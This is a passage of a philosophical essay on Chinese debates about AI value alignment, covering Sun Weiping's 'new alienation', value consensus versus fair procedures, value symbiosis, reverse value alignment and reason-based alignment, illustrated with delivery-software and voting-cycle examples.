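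Xu wants to combine the strengths of both, but he thinks this is hard, and a few of his own trials show why. The Chinese novelist Liu Qing had used a measure word normally reserved for clumps of plants to describe some young women standing together. ChatGPT responded by discussing cultural differences in personal space, while DeepSeek explained the image and compared it to a line in the ancient *Book of Songs*. But when Xu had both models continue a story set at the end of the Han dynasty, DeepSeek made villains of a vulnerable group to add suspense, and ChatGPT did not. DeepSeek was better at handling harmless preconceptions, and ChatGPT was better at avoiding harmful prejudice. These are single trials on since-replaced models, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

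In another trial, Xu posed as an unmarried woman who had a good income, owned her home and loved dogs and music, and whose parents wanted her to marry soon. DeepSeek advised her to put herself first and said her present life was right for her if she woke each morning looking forward to the day. Xu finds this answer typical of Western liberalism because it mentioned no duty to raise children or continue the community. He concludes that Chinese online writing about marriage now mostly reflects urban middle-class women, and that Confucian voices have almost vanished from it.

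If Xu is right, a Chinese company that trains its model on Chinese text can still miss the values he regards as Chinese. But the trial can't show that the data were responsible. The woman had said she was in no hurry, so a model that simply followed its user would have given much the same advice. The urban women whose writing Xu complains about are Chinese too, and freedom is one of the core values, so he may have found a disagreement within the national community.

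His own list of what a machine should screen out has a similar problem. It includes xenophobia and terrorism, but also separatism and subversion, which Article 4 forbids as well. Xu defines prejudice by how people handle evidence, and a separatist may handle evidence well. Separatism and subversion must therefore be on the list because of some other standard, probably the state's.

*Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, identifies hidden choices of this kind throughout work on pluralistic alignment. Developers decide what counts as a value, which population to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts. Each decision also relies on an assumption about what makes it legitimate, and developers rarely defend that assumption. The speaker warns of "pluralistic washing", in which developers add a few perspectives without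 thinking seriously about democracy or pluralism.

The common values of humanity face this suspicion both as Western values and as Chinese ones. Wang Tingyou's *"共同价值"不是西方所谓"普世价值"* ("Common Values" Are Not the West's So-Called "Universal Values", 2016) rejects the idea that endorsing the six values means endorsing the Western theory of universal values. Yet Zhang, who supports the list, says that it was put forward on the basis of Chinese values, which he calls "the foundation of the foundation". A sceptic in Brazil or Kenya could object to either source. The best reply is that where a value comes from doesn't determine whether it is sound. The numerals 0 to 9 came from India and work everywhere. But people agree on how to use numerals, not on what democracy means. The *People's Daily* commentator treats it mostly as a relation between states, while many other people understand it as competitive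 elections. Whoever labels the training examples for "democracy" chooses between these readings.

### The Beijing debate

Chinese philosophers debated much of this at Beijing Normal University on 1 November 2026, at the launch of a state-funded project on generative AI. Guangming Online (2026), in its report on *生成式人工智能的价值观对齐研究* (Research on Aligning the Value Outlook of Generative AI), describes a session on whether the project should use the term 价值对齐 or 价值观对齐. The extra character changes "value" to "value outlook", meaning a person's or a society's whole view of what matters. Tian Haiping, who opened the session, uses the shorter term for the technical side of alignment. The longer term adds the questions of whose outlook it is, which culture it belongs to and which institutions support it. Tian thinks the two should work together, with developers embedding values that society agrees on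 and then correcting the system as people use it.

The distinction is useful, but it can make the technical half sound more neutral than it is. The dam's engineers still have to choose among the manager and two sets of farmers. Ren Xiaoming, who leads one of the project's five parts, warned at the same meeting of "data hegemony" in deciding whose values serve as the benchmark.

Another session discussed value subjectivism, which treats values as judgements that rest on people's psychology. Lan Jiufu argued that applying it directly to alignment would remove the objective standard that alignment needs. Sun's talk of value subjects needn't be subjectivist. If value depends on needs, as Chinese Marxists commonly hold, people can be wrong about it. The dam manager may sincerely judge that the foreign farmers will manage without the water, but their crops will still die. An account based on needs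 gives a machine some facts to get right, whoever its user is, but doesn't settle how to divide 12 units of water among people who all need them.

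## What technical alignment leaves unsettled

The dam's engineers can measure how badly each farmer needs water, but somebody still has to divide it. Sun's writings contain much of the material for an argument that engineers can't do this alone. He is not known to have set the argument out himself, so this is a reconstruction:

1. Algorithms are not value-neutral, because they contain a selection of values. (Stated in the 2024 paper on algorithmic discrimination.)
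2. Intelligent technology is the basic technical support of the whole society (stated in the 2022 paper on alienation), so this selection affects people who had no part in making it (inferred).
3. All people should have the status of value subjects. (Stated in the 2024 paper.)
4. People's values conflict, and engineering can carry out a choice between them but cannot justify one. (Inferred. Sun mentions "value selection" but not the limits of engineering.)
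5. Only social value consensus, meaning enough agreement on values and their priority to give a machine a target, can justify a choice that affects everyone and still treats them all as value subjects. (Inferred. Sun comes nearest to it when he calls the socialist core values a common denominator.)

Conclusion: engineering cannot finish the job of alignment without social value consensus. (Inferred.)

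The weak point of this argument is the claim that *only* consensus will do.

Tang Shiqi (2026), a professor of international relations at Peking University, makes a related argument in *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (When Machines Begin to Think, How Should People Live with Them?). Tang argues that because AI learns from a human record full of deceit, plunder and war, people must first establish humane relations with one another if they want good relations with machines. This precondition is very demanding, since people will not postpone AI until wars end.

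### People as "vassals"

Sun's "new alienation" builds on Marx's idea that workers under capitalism make things that belong to someone else, and that these products become an alien power over them. Work becomes something they do only to survive, which cuts them off from one another and from the free, creative activity that Marx thought distinctively human.

In Sun's version, the alien power is intelligent technology. According to his 2022 abstract, it dominates people openly or covertly and makes them the "vassals" and "slaves" of a "high-speed intelligent social system". As machines keep replacing human work, the "digital poor" lose the opportunities and values that labour offers. The economy then excludes them, and their existence becomes "empty and absurd". Marx's factory workers could strike because the owner needed them. In Chongqing University's summary of his 2024 lecture, Sun worries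 about people whom employers consider "less exploitable", and these people have no labour to withhold because employers don't need it.

These problems can arise even when the machine obeys. Suppose a food delivery company tells its software to cut delivery times without breaking the law or deceiving anyone. Each week the software sets a target equal to the average time riders took the week before, and riders who miss it get fewer shifts. The first target is 30 minutes. If every rider beats each target by a minute to be safe, the target falls to 29 minutes the next week and to 20 after ten weeks. The riders would all be better off if they slowed down together, but any rider who slows down alone loses shifts. Their own work produces the data used to make them work faster, much as Marx described.

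Aligning software with each rider separately would not help, because an assistant serving one rider would advise riding faster. The manager may not be free either, if rival companies use similar software and customers choose whoever is quickest. This is one way to understand why Sun speaks of the domination of "human beings" and not just of workers.

Other Marxists think Sun blames the wrong thing. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* (AI and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence), Wang Shuixing (2022) cites Sun's 2020 article and groups the "new alienation" with the singularity and the "useless class" as doomsday talk. Wang argues that AI can replace people's labour but not people, that capital is what alienates them, and that under socialism the same machines would free everyone's time for science and art. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan Wei (2021) likewise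 argues that the benefits and risks of AI come from its use, which depends on how a society organises production.

The example of the delivery company partly supports their view. If the riders owned the company, they could keep the delivery target at 28 minutes or more. But a riders' cooperative that competed with other cooperatives would feel the same pressure to speed up. Wang Shuixing, who wants society to plan production, would reply that planning removes the competition. The planners would then have to decide how fast riders should go, and give a reason that both riders and customers could accept.

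The disagreement between Wang Shuixing and Sun is also smaller than it looks. Wang concedes that technology won't remove alienation without a change in the social system, and Sun's remedy includes "the construction of an ideal society". They differ more over work. Wang expects people to keep the creative jobs, and quotes with approval a claim that AI creates nothing new, which is harder to defend now. Sun used machine-made poetry and music in his lecture to show how productive intelligent systems already were.

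The rest of Sun's remedy is human development and an "ecological system" in which people and intelligent machines evolve and grow together. The goal is human liberty and "all-round and free development". In the lecture he was a little more concrete, calling for education reforms to help people adapt to social change and work alongside machines. Education may help a rider get a better job, but it doesn't change the target for the riders who remain.

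The new alienation also shows that consensus would not be enough. Even if nearly everyone in a city agreed that fast, cheap delivery is good, the riders would still be trying to beat their own average delivery times.

### Narrow agreement and fair procedures

Many people who work on AI safety would say that the argument sets too high a standard, because a machine needn't know how a society ranks quiet against speed to be safe. It needs to avoid killing people, deceiving them and resisting shutdown, and people already agree on these points. Gan and Peng take a similar approach when they choose a single norm, natural justice, from everything humanity might share. Xu does something similar when he screens out clearly harmful prejudice and leaves other cultural differences alone.

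This is a good objection. The farmers on both sides of the border disagree about who should get the water, but none of them wants a machine that lies about how much there is. A laboratory can work on preventing such lies now, without waiting for philosophers or parliaments to settle the dispute.

Even narrow rules leave room for disagreement when someone applies them. Suppose a care robot looks after a woman with dementia, who asks every evening when her late husband will be home. Her daughter wants the robot to say "later", and her son calls that lying. Both accept the rule against deception, but they disagree about whether it covers this case. Still, such cases are borderline, and a robot that got them wrong would be much less dangerous than one that deceived people whenever it suited its goals.

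Sun's texts offer the better answer that a machine can comply with every item on the narrow list and still contribute to domination. The delivery software doesn't kill or lie to anyone. A defender of narrow agreement can reply that the riders' problem is a matter of labour law, not alignment. This objection is partly about what "alignment" means, but it does limit the conclusion. Engineers may be able to make machines safe in the narrow sense with very little consensus, but they need more to make machines serve everyone's values, and Sun wants "all people" to count.

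A more serious problem with the claim that consensus is necessary is that people who disagree about values often settle matters by procedure, such as voting, going to court, drawing lots or taking turns. A city council could hear from riders, customers and restaurants and then set a minimum delivery time, which would give the software its target. The losers would still think the number wrong, but they might accept the council's right to set it.

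Procedures have their own problems. Suppose riders, customers and restaurants have one vote each on what the software should put first:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | safety | low prices | speed |
| Customers | low prices | speed | safety |
| Restaurants | speed | safety | low prices |

Low prices beat speed by two votes to one, speed beats safety by two to one, and safety beats low prices by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the council votes first on low prices against speed and then puts the winner against safety, safety wins. If it starts with speed against safety and then puts the winner against low prices, low prices win.

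But councils and parliaments cope with this, usually by agreeing on the order in advance. So the premise about consensus is false as it stands. A society needs to agree either on the values or on a procedure for settling disputes about them, and a procedure is usually easier to agree on. A weaker form of the conclusion still holds, because engineers can supply neither the values nor the council's authority.

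Sun could accept this change without giving up much. The "dynamic evaluation and supervision" he recommends for algorithms is already a procedure, and treating all people as value subjects suggests who should take part in it, although his abstract describes no vote or consultation. His work on alienation also gives him grounds to argue that procedures alone are not enough. A procedure is fair only if the weaker parties can make the stronger ones listen. Even if the "digital poor" have a vote, a council can ignore them more easily than it can ignore riders who might strike, because the economy no longer depends on them.

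### Machines as partners

Some Chinese philosophers would change the goal. In *人工智能伦理治理范式* (The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of AI), Xia Yonghong (2025) argues that value alignment is neither desirable nor possible. It is undesirable because people's values differ and change, so a single standard is likely to entrench whichever values already dominate. It is impossible because machines lack common sense, much of which is unwritten skill, such as knowing how far to stand from a stranger in a lift.

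Xia illustrates the difficulty with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, so the robot wheels out both. An improved robot works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still considering whether moving the trolley will change the colour of the walls. A third robot is still sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. Xia says people avoid this problem because their bodies have needs, which make some things matter to them and others not. A machine with common sense would therefore need a vulnerable body. It would then develop its own values, which might be hostile to people.

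Xia proposes "value symbiosis" for such machines, based on two principles. Mutual benefit means people and machines each do better when the other flourishes. Designers could give them separate niches, with machines in the desert and people on the sunny plains, or complementary skills, with people generating the electricity that machines run on. Mutual recognition means each side values the other for its own sake, not merely for its usefulness. Xia adds this second principle because people have often fought over religion and ideology when their material interests didn't require it.

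The case for giving machines vulnerable bodies looks weaker now than when Xia made it, because language models regularly infer what people mean but don't say, and they have no bodies. If machines don't need vulnerable bodies for this, there is less reason to build the ones that would make symbiosis necessary.

Xia's symbiosis sounds very like Sun's "joint evolution", and both men want machines to help people flourish. But Xia adopts a posthumanist philosophy that refuses to put human dignity above everything else, while Sun's goal is human liberty. Sun would also have reason to dislike some of Xia's details. Xia suggests that machines could lay bricks while people write poems, but in Sun's account machines already write poems and bricklayers lose their jobs. Xia also describes people spending their days generating power for a superintelligence, a role that sounds rather like a vassal's.

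Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue are closer to Sun Weiping in their diagnosis. They describe three stages of "reverse value alignment", in which people come to adopt the values of machines. In the first stage, deception, companies sell opaque systems as already aligned and users lower their guard. In the second, people hand over their authority by depending on AI for judgements and phrasing their thoughts in ways that suit it. In the third, "reverse colonisation", whatever a machine can't calculate loses its importance, and ways of thinking that resemble AI take priority. They call this "AI fetishism" and treat it as a form of alienation, which can happen without any intent on the machine's part.

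If this happens, it also damages the argument from consensus, because a society could reach agreement by absorbing the same opinions from the same few systems. Engineers would then have a target, but one the systems had helped to set, and the people Sun Weiping calls "vassals" would have approved their own position.

The remedy is where they part from him. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue want people to regard AI as a second subject, at least in principle, and to include it among the parties that society can hold responsible and punish. It is odd to treat people's excessive deference to machines by raising the machines' status, and a company might be glad to let its software take the blame. Their proposal to give AI a limited life is more promising. A "decay function" would reduce a system's abilities, or the weight of its decisions, as time passes. If that weight halved every year, then after *t*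 years it would be

weight = starting weight × (1/2)^*t*

and after three years only an eighth would remain. Somebody would have to decide whether to renew the system, which would give people a regular occasion to ask whether they still want what it does. This would fit Sun Weiping's call for continuing supervision, and it doesn't require anyone to treat the machine as a subject.

### Reasons and revisable goals

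*"Value Alignment" or "Reason Alignment"?* (2025) traces the mistake to ethical theory. Value alignment assumes that a machine with the right values will act rightly, which makes what is right depend on what is valuable. The paper argues that this view can't properly analyse value and has trouble making room for duties. It instead explains value in terms of rightness, and rightness in terms of reasons. Suppose the delivery company has promised a rider Sunday off, but customers would gain slightly more from the rider's work than the rider would lose. A machine that only adds up value will break the promise, whereas one that follows reasons can treat the promise itself as a reason to give the rider Sunday off.

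This conflicts with Sun's approach, which starts from values and their subjects. In practice he could accept much of it, since the justice he wants in algorithms presumably includes duties to individuals. But reasons conflict too. If the restaurant will close unless someone works on Sunday, people will disagree about how much the promise weighs, and the theory again doesn't provide the answer the machine needs.

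*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms* defends value alignment against both symbiosis and reason alignment. It treats these as bottom-up approaches that can't replace a general norm for the whole design but can fit within one. It allows any concrete goal to be revised for sufficient reasons, but subjects this rule to a higher criterion, that people and machines must live together in a way everyone could adopt. The delivery software does badly on this criterion if we read it as Kant might. "Beat the average" can't work as a policy for everybody, because when all the riders follow it, the average falls and nobody gains.

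This proposal is the easiest of the four to combine with Sun's views. It reflects the same hope that people and machines can develop together, and it provides a rule for his "dynamic evaluation." It also makes the demand for consensus more realistic, because a society can adopt a goal provisionally while people go on arguing about it. However, the norm does not specify who judges whether the reasons for a change are good enough. If the company does, it may long delay giving the riders their 28 minutes.
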